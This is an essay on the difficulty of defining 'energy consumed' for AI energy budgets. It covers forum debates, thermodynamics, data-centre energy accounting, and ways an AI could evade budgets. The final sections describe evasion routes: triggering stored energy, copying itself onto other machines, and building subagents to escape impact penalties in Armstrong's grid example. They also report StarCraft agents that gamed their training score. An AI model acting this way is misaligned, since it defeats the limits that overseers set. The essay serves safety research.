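# Energy and Entropy Budgets for AI: Why "Energy Consumed" Is Hard to Define

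## Why anyone would give an AI an energy budget

An energy budget for an AI is a limit on the energy it may use for a task. It is one of several proposals for keeping a capable AI harmless without first teaching it what people value. These proposals keep the AI's goal simple and limit the means it can use to pursue it. Energy seems like the obvious thing to limit because every computation and movement uses some, an electricity meter can measure it, and people can set a limit without settling an ethical question. The instruction "Answer this question and use no more than 100 kilowatt-hours" seems to have a definite meaning.

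Whether "energy consumed" has a clear definition is mostly a question about physics, and it is harder than it looks. People debated it in comment threads on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, and in a handful of papers about AI systems that would have little effect on the world. The exchanges about resource limits are short and informal, and several participants say they are unsure, but they found the main difficulty quickly.

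### A small goal does not keep the means small

An AI with modest aims may still use a lot of resources. Goethe's ballad *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* is an old illustration. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water for a bath, and the broom floods the house because he has forgotten the word that stops it. When he splits it with an axe, both halves go on carrying water.

This problem arises even when the task has an obvious end, so the apprentice's memory can't be the whole explanation. In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, a LessWrong thread from 2012, one commenter imagined asking a question-answering AI for the sum of 1+1, only for it to devote every resource it could get to looking for a contradiction in the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic. Suppose the AI's score is only the probability that its answer is correct, and it is already 99.9999% sure of "2". Using a warehouse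 full of computers to check the axioms day and night might raise that to 99.99999%. The gain is tiny, but the score includes no penalty for using resources, so the plan with the warehouse scores higher than the plan without one, and a plan with two warehouses scores higher still.

Another commenter found this silly, arguing that no company that wanted to sell answers would build such a thing, and that a reasonable machine would settle, within a reasonable time, for a solution 2 or 3 percent short of the best. That seems to be what a sensible designer would want. But "within a reasonable time" is itself a resource limit, so the commenter accepts that the machine needs one and disputes only how hard it is to write down.

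Steve Omohundro had described the general worry in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Computation and physical action need space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can still do work), and having more of these makes almost any goal easier to reach. AI systems with very different final goals would therefore tend to seek the same resources, even if no one asked them to. A system whose goal already penalizes resource use is an exception, and an energy budget is an attempt to build such a system.

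Much of the discussion concerned oracles, which are AIs whose designers restrict them to answering questions (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*). They look like the easiest case because a machine that only answers questions might seem to have no use for matter or energy beyond its own computer. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that an oracle could have such a use, and the LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI* summarises his reasoning. Very few of the things an oracle could believe are correct, so something in it must search for the correct ones, and that search is already the pursuit of a goal. More computing power would help the oracle search, so it might conclude that it could answer best by turning the matter outside its box, including people, into computers. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom were more hopeful in *Thinking inside the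 box* (2012), where they judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous.

### Ten megajoules, then 100 kilowatt-hours

An early budget appeared in 2010 in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a LessWrong thread about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A commenter called utilitymonster asked how much of the danger would go away if the AI had small ambitions. Another, wedrifid, answered that even an AI with an easy task would probably destroy whatever got in its way, which might be a person reaching for the off switch.

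A third commenter, soreff, concluded that the size of a goal does not directly limit the resources spent on it, and proposed limiting the resources instead. The AI could use up no more than 10 kilograms of matter and 10 megajoules of energy, no human lives, and nothing with a market value above $1,000. The list goes beyond physical quantities, perhaps because soreff already suspected that kilograms and joules would miss something. Even so, soreff expected the AI to think of something to use up that nobody had listed. Corporations pose a similar problem, soreff added, but at least they operate on human timescales. Ordinary design software is safe partly because it can affect only what its makers allow. A program that adjusts transistor widths will not break into the factory's control system, but an AI that can send any message anywhere is not restricted in this way.

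The running example comes from a proposal made a year and a half later. On 27 January 2012, Armstrong posted *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* on behalf of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, and asked for suggestions. One commenter suggested asking the machine whether it would use more than a millisecond, a watt, a cubic foot of space, 10²⁷ atoms, or a billion operations, and having it halt as soon as it hit any of these limits. Even this list left unclear what to count. Somebody pointed out that the machine might answer yes to the question about atoms if it counted the sun as its indirect source of power.

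Another commenter then suggested that it would be reasonable to give the oracle an energy budget by telling it, "Consuming no more than 100 kWh of energy (gross, total), answer the following question". The commenter could not think of a really dangerous attack that this left open, but expected to have missed some.

### What the proposal borrows from physics

The replies depend on a few physical terms. *Energy* is a quantity, measured in joules, that passes from one form to another while its total stays the same. Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?: Energy Can Neither Be Created Nor Destroyed* treats this as an absolute law but notes that it seems to conflict with daily experience, since a spark can start a fire and produce heat that was not there before. The energy was already in the chemical bonds of the fuel and the oxygen. The physics book *Waves in an Impossible Sea* compares energy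 to money that moves between accounts and can be tracked exactly with enough care. The book's notes add that this accounting works in small regions, but where Einstein's theory of gravity matters, the total energy over a large region has no unique definition.

*Power* is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. A limit on energy therefore doesn't restrict how fast an AI uses it. An AI could use 100 kWh by drawing 100 watts for six weeks or a gigawatt for about a third of a second.

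Energy never disappears, but a machine can use up *free energy*, the part that can still do work. *What is energy?* (2020) illustrates this with a roller-coaster. Without friction, the car would have just enough energy to climb back to its starting height. Real cars fall short because some of the energy has gone into warming the rails and stirring the air. That energy still exists, but the car can no longer use it.

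*Entropy* measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements of a system fit the same large-scale description. Energy spread through a room as slight warmth can be arranged in far more ways than the same energy stored in a battery, so its entropy is higher. The total entropy of an isolated system practically never falls, which is why the warm room does not recharge the battery.

The *future light cone* of an event is every place and time that a signal from the event could reach, travelling no faster than light. One second after an AI acts, this region covers the whole Earth and extends most of the way to the Moon, and it keeps growing. The AI's action cannot affect anything outside it.

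100 kWh is 3.6 × 10⁸ joules. A large electric car's battery holds about that much, and burning eleven litres of petrol releases about the same. It is enough to bring a tonne of tap water to the boil, and equals the energy released by about 86 kilograms of TNT. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in 100 kWh in six weeks, and a data-centre chip that draws 700 watts uses that much in six days. The 2010 proposal was much tighter, at 10 megajoules, which is less than 3 kWh, or about a day's food.

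### Loopholes, or the whole light cone

The first reply to the 100 kWh proposal pointed out that energy cannot be created or destroyed and that it spreads out through the surrounding space, so the limit depends on where one draws the boundary around what counts as "consumed". The commenter thought that drawing it properly might be as hard as solving Friendliness in general, the forum's term for giving an AI goals that are good for humanity. The proposer asked whether some measure of entropy would work better. The commenter replied that, as far as they knew, every simple rule of this kind "either leaves trivial loopholes" or makes the AI answerable for a large portion of the energy or entropy in its future light cone, an amount that would be huge and have little to do with how much harm the AI could do.

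Let C(a) be the energy that a rule counts against a plan a. For a budget of 100 kWh to be useful, C(a) must be below 100 kWh for the harmless plans one wants and above it for the plans one fears. A narrow rule, which counts only the electricity drawn through the AI's own power cable, puts some dangerous plans under budget, such as those in which another machine does the work. A wide rule, which counts every flow of energy that the plan alters, puts even fetching a fact from a library over budget. If every plan has the same enormous total, the total no longer affects which plan the AI picks. The claim is that no simple definition of C avoids both failures.

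The claim that no simple middle rule would work is a conjecture. The commenter admitted to lacking the knowledge or cleverness to find a way around it, and reported only that the idea had come up on the forum before without a solution. One good rule would refute the claim, but proving it would take an argument about all simple rules, and nobody in the thread defined "simple". The claim is plausible because a middle rule would have to separate the energy that an AI steers on purpose from the energy that its actions merely disturb. One commenter denied that any clear line exists between the two. However, the comparison with Friendliness seems too pessimistic. A rule that put most catastrophes over budget and most useful answers under it would be worth having, and it would not need a full account of human values.

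Two other responses in the thread took neither side. The proposer wondered whether an AI that did not know what "consumed" meant might do nothing, which would make the budget useless but harmless. Another participant thought the difficulty was overblown. They argued that many questions need only computing power and perhaps access to fairly static reference material, and that an AI that understands English well enough to be dangerous should also understand "be conservative and don't break the law". That suggestion relies on the AI to interpret an instruction correctly instead of on a physical definition, so it doesn't show that "energy consumed" can be defined.

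### A hard cap and a penalty

Even if the counting problem were solved, we would still have to decide how to use the count. A *hard cap* forbids using more than 100 kWh but doesn't penalize any use below that. The 1+1 oracle would then spend its entire allowance on re-checking the sum, which is wasteful but tolerable. A more awkward problem is that an AI that must never exceed the cap has a reason to check that it hasn't, and each check uses energy that must itself be checked. A commenter in the thread foresaw an infinite series of such restrictions. Another replied that for many search methods one can compute an upper bound on energy use before starting, and where such a bound exists, the series never begins.

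A *penalty* charges the AI from the first joule. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the general form as

U = u − μR

where u scores how well the AI does its task, R measures what the designers want little of, and μ sets how heavily R counts. The AI tries to make U as large as it can. In their paper R stands for impact on the world. Putting the energy used, E, in its place gives an energy penalty.

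Armstrong and Levinstein require that u have a maximum and that the AI be able to get close to it without much difficulty. Suppose instead that u has no maximum because it counts paperclips, and that each kilowatt-hour adds a fixed amount k to u. If the AI uses E kilowatt-hours and is penalized μ for each, then U = (k − μ)E. The best plan is to do nothing if k is smaller than μ, and to use all the energy there is if k is even slightly larger. A clever AI keeps finding ways to make more paperclips per kilowatt-hour, so k eventually exceeds μ.

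Suppose u has a maximum of 1, μ is 0.001 per kilowatt-hour, and a modest plan reaches u = 0.99 using 1 kWh. The modest plan scores 0.989. A plan that uses E kilowatt-hours can score at most 1 − 0.001E, so it can beat the modest plan only if E is below 11. However capable the AI is, it would spend at most 10 kWh more to gain the last hundredth of u. Without the modest plan, the guarantee is much weaker. The AI would only need to beat the score of zero it gets for doing nothing, so it could spend up to 1,000 kWh.

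Bounding u does not by itself limit the resources an AI uses. The oracle that checks 1+1 forever has a bounded score, since no probability exceeds 1, but it keeps using resources because its formula has no R. The penalty is also only as good as R. If the AI finds a plan that uses resources but for which R is zero, the penalty is zero however large μ is.

### What the AI uses and what it changes

The words "gross, total" in the 100 kWh proposal cover two different quantities. One is the energy the AI uses to do its work, and the other is the change it brings about in the world, which might also be expressed in kilowatt-hours. The two can differ greatly. Striking a match takes almost no energy and can burn down a forest, while a smelter uses 100 kWh to produce only about seven kilograms of aluminium. The gap is wider still for an oracle, since the most dangerous thing it does may be to write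 a sentence. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers.

The commenters in the thread moved from one quantity to the other. When someone objected that an AI could reorganise much of the world using 100 kWh, someone replied that "total" limits the reorganising too, and so treated the budget as a limit on change. The objector answered that, on this reading, any action, however small, would end up influencing the world by more than 100 kWh.

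A limit on change, unlike a limit on use, also needs a *baseline*, the course of events without the AI's action, to measure the change against. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI was never successfully turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they suggest sending the start signal along a wire through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the future given that the signal arrived with the future given that it did not.

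The two futures always differ somewhere, because any action or inaction has consequences that spread through the light cone. So Armstrong and Levinstein compare the futures only on a long list of chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI's own electricity consumption cannot be on the list, because it depends too directly on whether the AI is running. The whole county's consumption can be, if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise. An energy budget that covers only the AI's own consumption therefore limits a variable that their method has to leave out.

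## What it means to consume energy

A computer that draws one kilowatt warms a room about as much as an electric heater that draws one kilowatt. Both turn electricity into heat, and neither destroys any energy. For any region of space and any stretch of time,

ΔE = E_in − E_out

where E_in is the energy that crosses the region's boundary inwards, E_out is the energy that crosses it outwards, and ΔE is the change in the energy stored inside. This is the first law of thermodynamics written as a balance, and it has no term for energy consumed.

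If we draw the boundary around a 100-kilogram server that uses 10 kilowatts, the metal warms by perhaps 30 degrees in the first minutes, which stores about 0.4 kWh. Once the temperature settles, ΔE is zero and so is the server's net intake, because each hour 10 kWh of electricity enters and 10 kWh of heat leaves. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) points out that every joule servers draw must end up in the environment as waste heat. After a year the owner has paid for 87,600 kWh, but the server holds only 0.4 kWh more than it did when it was cold.

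So someone who writes "consuming no more than 100 kWh" must mean something other than a loss of energy. The phrase has several possible meanings, and each requires some decision before anyone can calculate the amount consumed.

### What "consumed" could mean

*Gross inflow* is the obvious candidate because it is what an electricity bill records. Measuring it requires a boundary, a start and end time, and a list of the kinds of energy that count. The list takes some care to write. Suppose ten litres of water a minute cool the 10-kilowatt server, entering at 30 °C. Measured from 0 °C, the water carries heat in at about 21 kilowatts, twice the rate at which electricity enters. It leaves at about 44 °C, carrying 31 kilowatts. Nobody would want to count the incoming heat as consumption, and its size depends on the arbitrary choice of 0 °C as the starting point. A sensible list would include electricity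 and fuel and leave out warm water, but a capable AI might find a source of energy that isn't on it.

*Net inflow* avoids the problem with the water because subtracting the outflow cancels the arbitrary starting point, leaving only the change in stored energy. But a charging battery has a large net inflow although it has used nothing up, an unplugged laptop has a negative one, and the server could run for centuries without approaching a net limit of 100 kWh.

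*Heat released* gives the right answer for the server but not for machines that store energy or move heat. A pump that lifts water into a reservoir might take in 100 kWh and release only 20 kWh as heat, storing the rest in the raised water. A heat pump can release 3 kWh of heat indoors for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it uses, because it draws the other 2 kWh from the air outside. Using this measure therefore requires specifying where to count the heat and for how long.

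*Free energy lost* is closer to what people mean when they say that a battery is used up. For a system held at a fixed temperature T and a fixed volume, the free energy is

F = U − TS

where U is the energy inside and S is the entropy. The fall in F is the most work that one could get out of the change. At fixed pressure one uses a slightly different formula, so the temperature and the constraints both have to be stated. One also has to say which processes are possible. In ordinary chemistry a litre of water has almost no work left to give. Yet fusing the deuterium in it, a heavy form of hydrogen, would release roughly as much energy as burning 300 litres of petrol. Leaving fusion out of the definition is reasonable for a chemical plant. It is a riskier assumption about an AI that might be better at engineering than the person who wrote the definition.

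*Exergy destroyed* extends the idea to things that start out hotter, colder, more compressed or more concentrated than their surroundings. Exergy is the maximum work obtainable from something as it comes to equilibrium with a stated environment. Real processes produce entropy, and Thermopedia, an engineering encyclopedia, gives the potential work that this wastes as

exergy destroyed = T₀ × entropy produced

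where T₀ is the temperature of the environment in kelvin. Engineers call this the Gouy–Stodola relation.

Suppose a chip at 60 °C turns 1 kWh of electricity into heat, and the outside air is at 20 °C. An ideal engine working between those temperatures could turn 12 percent of the heat back into work, so the chip has destroyed 0.88 kWh of exergy. The remaining 0.12 kWh disappears as the heat cools to 20 °C, unless somebody uses it first, for instance to warm nearby flats. Once all the heat has reached the outside air, the exergy destroyed equals the electricity drawn.

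For an ordinary server, the electricity that enters, the heat that leaves, the free energy lost and the exergy destroyed are all about equal. Only net inflow differs. I think this is why "energy consumed" sounds well defined. But the measures differ when a machine stores energy, moves heat or makes materials, and a plan with large physical effects would probably involve all three.

### Choosing the environment

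Exergy depends on T₀, the temperature of the system's surroundings. The French engineering school Mines Paris notes that exergy is therefore not strictly a state function, which is a quantity that depends only on the system's own condition. A tank of water at a given hot temperature has more exergy on a cold day than on a warm one.

Calculating the exergy of a material requires further choices, because an environment also has a chemical composition. According to the Exergoecology Portal, a website about exergy and natural resources, the engineer Jan Szargut measured the work obtainable as a substance turns reversibly into common reference substances in the air, the Earth's crust or seawater. Other authors chose the most stable substances instead. Some of these, including certain nitrates, are very rare in nature because the reactions that form them are blocked. A tonne of ore can have different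 amounts of exergy under the two conventions.

These definitions also treat the environment as too large for the process to disturb. McGraw Hill's *Glossary* includes this in its definition of "environment". In 2020, *The Gouy-Stodola Theorem and the derivation of exergy revised* dropped the assumption that the outside temperature and pressure are constant, which added two terms to the formula for the maximum useful work. For a data centre, the outdoor air is close enough to an undisturbed environment. But an AI that could change the climate would change the environment against which the rule measures its consumption. An AI that moved its machines into deep space could reject heat at about 3 kelvin, where an ideal engine would turn 99 percent of the heat from a 20 °C object into work. The same heat has no exergy on Earth when T₀ is 20 °C.

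Gaggioli (2012), in *The Dead State*, disputes that a reference environment is needed. Following Josiah Willard Gibbs, he starts from the available energy of a "body", which can be any system, however complex. One could treat a server and the room around it as a single body and ask how much work it could yield before everything in it reached equilibrium. This removes the outside environment from the definition, but someone still has to decide what belongs to the body, so an energy budget would still have the boundary problem.

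### One question, several boundaries

Engineers who measure the electricity behind AI answers face the same choice of boundary, and it greatly affects their results. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the power going into the machines that serve Gemini, Google's AI assistant, including the smaller models that rank, classify and route prompts. They then added idle machines and the building's overhead, and divided by the number of prompts over a day or longer. The table shows the energy used for the median text prompt of May 2025 as the boundary widens from the chip outwards. The last row is an estimate that assumes a gas-fired power station turns half the energy in its fuel into electricity and the grid loses 5 percent.

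| Boundary | Energy per prompt | Ratio to the AI chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh | 1 |
| Adding ordinary processors and memory | 0.20 Wh | 1.4 |
| Adding idle machines held in reserve | 0.22 Wh | 1.6 |
| Adding cooling and power conversion | 0.24 Wh | 1.7 |
| Counting the gas burned instead of the electricity | 0.51 Wh | 3.6 |

Elsworth and colleagues also give a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh; the comprehensive figure is 2.4 times that. The narrow figure is lower both because it counts only the AI chips and because it covers only the most efficient tenth of the data centres. Counting only the chips accounts for a factor of about 1.7, and the choice of data centres for the other 1.4. In the running example, 100 kWh is enough for a million median prompts by the narrow count and about 417,000 by the comprehensive one.

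More careful metering wouldn't settle how to count the idle machines. Google keeps them ready for surges and breakdowns, so their electricity is part of what the service uses. But they would have drawn the same power if Gemini had declined one prompt. Dividing their electricity among the prompts gives an average, which can differ a lot from the amount that one more prompt adds. The average is useful for measuring the footprint of the whole service, but a budget meant to influence an AI's choices should count only the energy that each choice adds or saves.

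The building's share isn't constant either. Engineers express it as power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is the data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. Google reports an average of 1.09, while *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) gives a world average of 1.56. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (2026) reports PUE alongside energy measurements of a machine with eight H100 chips. The PUE ranged from 1.25 to 1.60 during the measurements, partly because of the outdoor temperature. Counted at the level of the building, the same calculation could therefore use 28 percent more electricity at one time than at another.

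Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of energy per AI task and recorded which parts of the system each one included. Of the 132 with a usable value, 127 include the AI chips and 94 fully include the building's overhead, but only one fully includes idle capacity. None includes hardware manufacturing. Bahi attributes most of the disagreement between estimates to differences in what people count and which task they measure. This seems right for standard chatbots, since five independent estimates fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh when they cover the same parts of the system and the same task. The full range for a short answer, from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh, is due more to model size and estimation method.

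### Fuel, factories and training

Moving the boundary to the power station roughly doubles the figure if the station burns gas. The 0.24 Wh prompt requires about 0.77 Wh of heat from fission if a nuclear plant turns a third of its heat into electricity, or about 1.3 Wh of sunlight if solar panels convert a fifth of what they receive. Most of that sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Someone made this point in the 2012 thread about counting the sun as an oracle's indirect power source.

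A grid also mixes the output of many power stations, so nobody can trace a particular joule back to its fuel. Companies therefore rely partly on contracts to attribute their electricity to sources. For 2024, Google reported 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour based on the grids that supplied it, and 94 grams after crediting its clean energy purchases. Those figures are for emissions, but an energy rule that counted the fuel used to power an AI would need a similar convention.

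Manufacture and training come before the question, and many later questions share them. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, propose a formula that spreads them out. Taking one query as the unit, it becomes

C = C_query + (t/L) × C_hardware + (C_experiments + C_training)/N

where t is the time the query occupies the hardware, L is the hardware's useful life, and N is the number of queries the model will answer over its whole lifetime. They describe how to attribute the cost of manufacture as an open problem.

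N is a problem because nobody knows its value when the model answers a question. Suppose training took 50 GWh. If the model answers a trillion questions, each question's share is 0.05 Wh, which adds little to the comprehensive Google figure. If the company withdraws the model after ten billion questions, the share is 5 Wh, about twenty times the energy of the prompt itself. Whether today's answer was within budget would then depend on what the company does with the model years later.

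L is also a convention. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) estimates the emissions from manufacturing part of the French supercomputer Jean Zay. It spreads them over 10 years for computing hardware, 9 for storage, 20 for cooling and 25 for the power chain, which gives about 176 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Assuming a five-year life for the computing hardware would raise the annual figure to about 251 tonnes for the same machines. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) finds no standard convention for spreading manufacturing emissions over use, and notes that companies have business reasons to keep the necessary data confidential.

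The amount of energy that training adds in practice is uncertain. On a podcast (Frazier, Chowdhury and Zhao, *AI and Energy*, 2025), Mosharaf Chowdhury of the University of Michigan said he had heard from providers that training takes 30 to 40 percent of the energy and answering takes the rest. Spreading training over the answers would add 43 to 67 percent to the energy of each answer. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) cites an estimate that answering takes 80 to 90 percent of AI computing, which suggests a smaller addition. Both figures are second-hand, and computing is only a rough guide to energy.

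Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, calls the omission of training a major exclusion for anyone who wants the full life-cycle impact. The omission matters much less for a safety budget, because the company has already used the 50 GWh and no answer the AI gives can change that. Counting all of it against the first question would exceed the 100 kWh budget 500,000 times over and rule out every answer, harmless or not. The energy for training a new model matters more, because an AI might cause that training to happen.

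### Where the question ends, and where the AI ends

*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates that large models use a median of 0.31 Wh to answer a single prompt, including the data center's overhead. The estimate rises to 3.91 Wh when the answer is about 15 times as long, as it can be when a model reasons at length before replying.

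The unit is harder to define for an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps. One request can trigger dozens of model calls, each of which processes a growing record of the work so far. Bahi puts a short chat answer at 0.34 Wh and a task delegated to a coding agent at 150 Wh, about 440 times as much. The agent figure is weak evidence because it rests on one analyst's estimate from usage logs, but even its lower bound of 60 Wh is far above the chat figure. The choice of what to count as part of the task can therefore affect the total much more than the choice of whether to include cooling.

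Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled a university that estimates its AI electricity use by multiplying a typical figure per query by the number of prompts its users type. The resulting estimate is too low by a factor of about 3.4 under present use and about 15 in a 2030 scenario with heavy agent use. The shortfall comes partly from a minority of requests that use a lot of energy and partly from extra calls that users never see. The model relies on many assumptions, and elsewhere the paper gives an error of only a factor of two to six, so the direction of the error is more reliable than its size.

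Even within one machine, deciding how much of the energy to attribute to the AI takes some interpretation. A server may process many people's questions together, and its chips draw some power whether or not they are working. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) describes tools that divide a machine's energy among its programs by how heavily each uses the processor or how much memory it occupies. These methods can give different answers for the same program, and the machine's wiring doesn't determine which is right.

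An energy budget needs to specify whether it covers a whole task or each running program. If an AI starts a second copy of itself and each uses 60 kWh, the pair is over budget if the limit applies to the task, but both are within it if the limit applies to each program. The budget also needs to specify whether it includes machines that the AI rents from another company, whose electricity appears on someone else's meter. These gaps would exist even for an AI that was trying to keep to the budget. The next section discusses how an AI might exploit them.

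The energy used by people who carry out the AI's requests is even harder to account for. Suppose the AI asks a technician to drive 100 kilometres to inspect a machine. The car burns about 64 kWh of petrol, and the technician's body uses a little over 2 kWh of food that day. The petrol seems to count as the AI's consumption if the technician made the trip only because of the request, but not if the technician was going to drive there anyway. The food mostly doesn't count, because the technician would have eaten regardless. A meter can't detect whether the trip would have happened without the request, so even a rule about energy used needs a baseline once other people are involved.

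### When energy itself becomes hard to define

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, sets a more fundamental limit on the assumption, made so far, that the total energy in a region is well defined. Someone in a freely falling lift feels no gravity, and no experiment in a small enough lift would reveal the gravitational field outside. Switching to the viewpoint of someone falling past a point could therefore make any gravitational energy assigned to that point vanish, though the energy of ordinary matter doesn't vanish in this way. Physicists can define the total energy of an isolated object as seen from far away, and they have proposed several definitions for finite regions, but none of these gives a generally valid amount of gravitational energy per cubic metre.

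The expansion of the universe adds another difficulty. The mathematician Emmy Noether showed that energy conservation depends on the background staying the same over time, but the large-scale shape of an expanding universe changes. As light crosses expanding space, its wavelength stretches and each photon loses energy. Photons in the oldest light astronomers can see have about 1/1,100 of their original energy, and there is no simple way to account for the missing energy elsewhere. Matter and radiation still obey a local energy balance, but the equation ΔE = E_in − E_out has no simple counterpart for the universe as a whole.

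None of this matters for a data centre. The gravitational field around it hardly changes and the Earth doesn't expand with the universe, so the ordinary energy balance holds far more precisely than any electricity meter can measure. But it matters for a rule that adds up energy across a future light cone billions of light-years wide. The total would be meaningless without a specified definition of energy and a way to compare distant regions at different times.

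## Ways to act outside a narrow budget

The simplest budget rule meters the AI's power cable and allows any plan that draws at most 100 kWh through it. This is easy to check, but nearly all the energy an AI might use is outside the cable, so a plan can have large physical effects while drawing very little through it.

In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, the commenter who objected that 100 kWh could reorganise much of the world also said the limit would allow the AI to use 100 kWh to create a new entity that would do the work and bring back the answer. People who replied discussed only the word "total" and whether it put every act over the limit.

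A designer would probably start by limiting the energy drawn through a metered cable, then revise the rule each time someone found a way around it, so it matters what those revisions lead to.

### A spark and a fuel depot

A spark of one millijoule can ignite petrol vapour mixed with air. A tank that holds 10,000 cubic metres of petrol contains about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 91 GWh, so a fire that consumes it releases about 3 × 10¹⁷ times the energy of the spark. An AI would also spend energy on planning and sending commands. If that takes 1 kWh, the fire still releases 91 million times as much energy as the AI spent, and the AI has 99 kWh of its budget left. The rule permits this because the energy was already in the petrol and did not come through the cable.

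Useful machines depend on the same leverage. A 10-kilowatt motor that takes six minutes to open a dam's gate uses 1 kWh. If a million cubic metres of water then fall 100 metres, they release about 270 MWh.

Widening the budget to count any stored energy that the AI's actions release would put the fire far over the limit, but it would do the same to opening the dam gate, even if the operator asked for this to prevent a flood. An AI that helped to run a 500-megawatt power station would exceed its limit in less than a second.

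The designer might exempt energy that people would have released anyway, but this would exempt part of the fire's energy, because people would have burned the petrol in their cars. If drivers cannot replace the petrol and drive less as a result, the total energy released that year is the same with or without the fire. Counting hour by hour would include the fire, but it would also count heating a water tank at noon instead of at six against the AI's budget.

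### A second machine

The AI could also have another machine do the work. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that an AI needs to learn a skill only once, after which people can copy and network the software freely. Suppose the AI is a one-terabyte file. Sending it at a gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, and a sending machine that draws one kilowatt uses 0.28 kWh in that time. The budget would be enough to send about 360 copies. If each copy then ran on a 10-kilowatt server for a year, the copies would use over 31 GWh in total, and other people's electricity meters would record all of it.

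*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a much simpler setting. Researchers trained agents by trial and error to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents' scores rose because they had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them, at which point the game's built-in AI took over their units and fought competently. The researchers had assumed that the agents were learning to fight. Nothing suggests that the agents understood what they were doing. Training favoured whatever raised their score, and their score included what the built-in AI achieved. The researchers changed the software so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

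The equivalent fix for an energy budget is to count the energy used by every successor. This rule is easy to state for exact copies, but an AI could also write a different program, rent an existing one, or change the settings of a machine that was already running. Counting every machine the AI affects would cover these cases, but it would also include the dozens of machines that handle a single email.

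### Armstrong's grid

Stuart Armstrong examined the successor problem for impact penalties in two posts from early 2020, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* and *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. He tested attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an AI for changes in its estimated ability to achieve various goals. The penalty is intended to stop the AI from gaining power.

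His main example has a robot, A, which moves one square per turn on a grid. A gets a reward the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The reward is γᵗ if that happens after t turns, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so reaching the button sooner is better. There is also a red button, whose only purpose is to measure A's power. If A needs d turns to reach it, then A's power is

V = γᵈ

A starts eight turns away. One version of the penalty compares A's power with what it would have been if A had never moved, and charges only for increases:

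D = max(0, γᵈ − γ⁸)

With γ = 0.9, a robot next to the red button has a power of 0.9, compared with a baseline of 0.43, so the penalty before weighting is 0.47.

1. The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one. If the penalty has a high weight, A takes a winding corridor that stays at least eight squares from the red button. This takes 28 turns, and the reward is 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05.
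2. The parts of a second robot lie next to A. A assembles them without the legs, gives the new robot a fixed program to walk straight to the blue button, and then attaches the legs.
3. A stays where it is while the second robot walks down the short corridor in nine turns. Even when the second robot is one square from the red button, A is still eight turns away, so V has not changed and the penalty is zero.
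4. If building the robot took five turns, the blue button goes down after 14 turns and the reward is about 0.23. Building is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns.

The penalty still has some effect. If the second robot would obey when A shouted "go south", A could get the red button pressed in one turn, so A's power would rise and it would be penalized. A therefore has to give up control of the second robot. The second robot also can't step on the red button itself, because A could then score on that button just by waiting. Armstrong describes this as a rule against gaining the power to do something weakening into a rule against doing it.

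Another version of the penalty compares each turn only with what would have happened if A had done nothing on that turn, so A gets no penalty when it does nothing. A therefore programs the second robot to stay still for two turns, so that activating it doesn't disturb A's route to the red button, and then to do whatever A would like. A then stands still for ever. In the earlier post's example, the second robot walks to a square that lets it teleport anywhere, which is the kind of power the penalty was supposed to prevent.

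A cap on one machine's electricity is easier to evade than Armstrong's penalty. To evade the penalty, his robot has to give up control of its successor, because that control counts as part of the robot's own power. An AI under the 100 kWh rule could keep directing the second machine in every detail, because a meter doesn't measure control.

Armstrong considered adding the second robot's power to the penalty, but found that this requires knowing in advance what counts as a subagent. A could instead roll a boulder onto the blue button, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to go elsewhere. But he could not see how a boulder whose momentum carries it past the red button differs from a robot whose program carries it past.

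One commenter suggested removing the comparison with doing nothing, but thought this would give the AI a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the measured goals, because the penalty does not distinguish people from subagents. The commenter compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age, among other things, and the commenter concluded that a robust measure would need many such details. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that simple measures already work in complex environments and that responsibility is a distraction.

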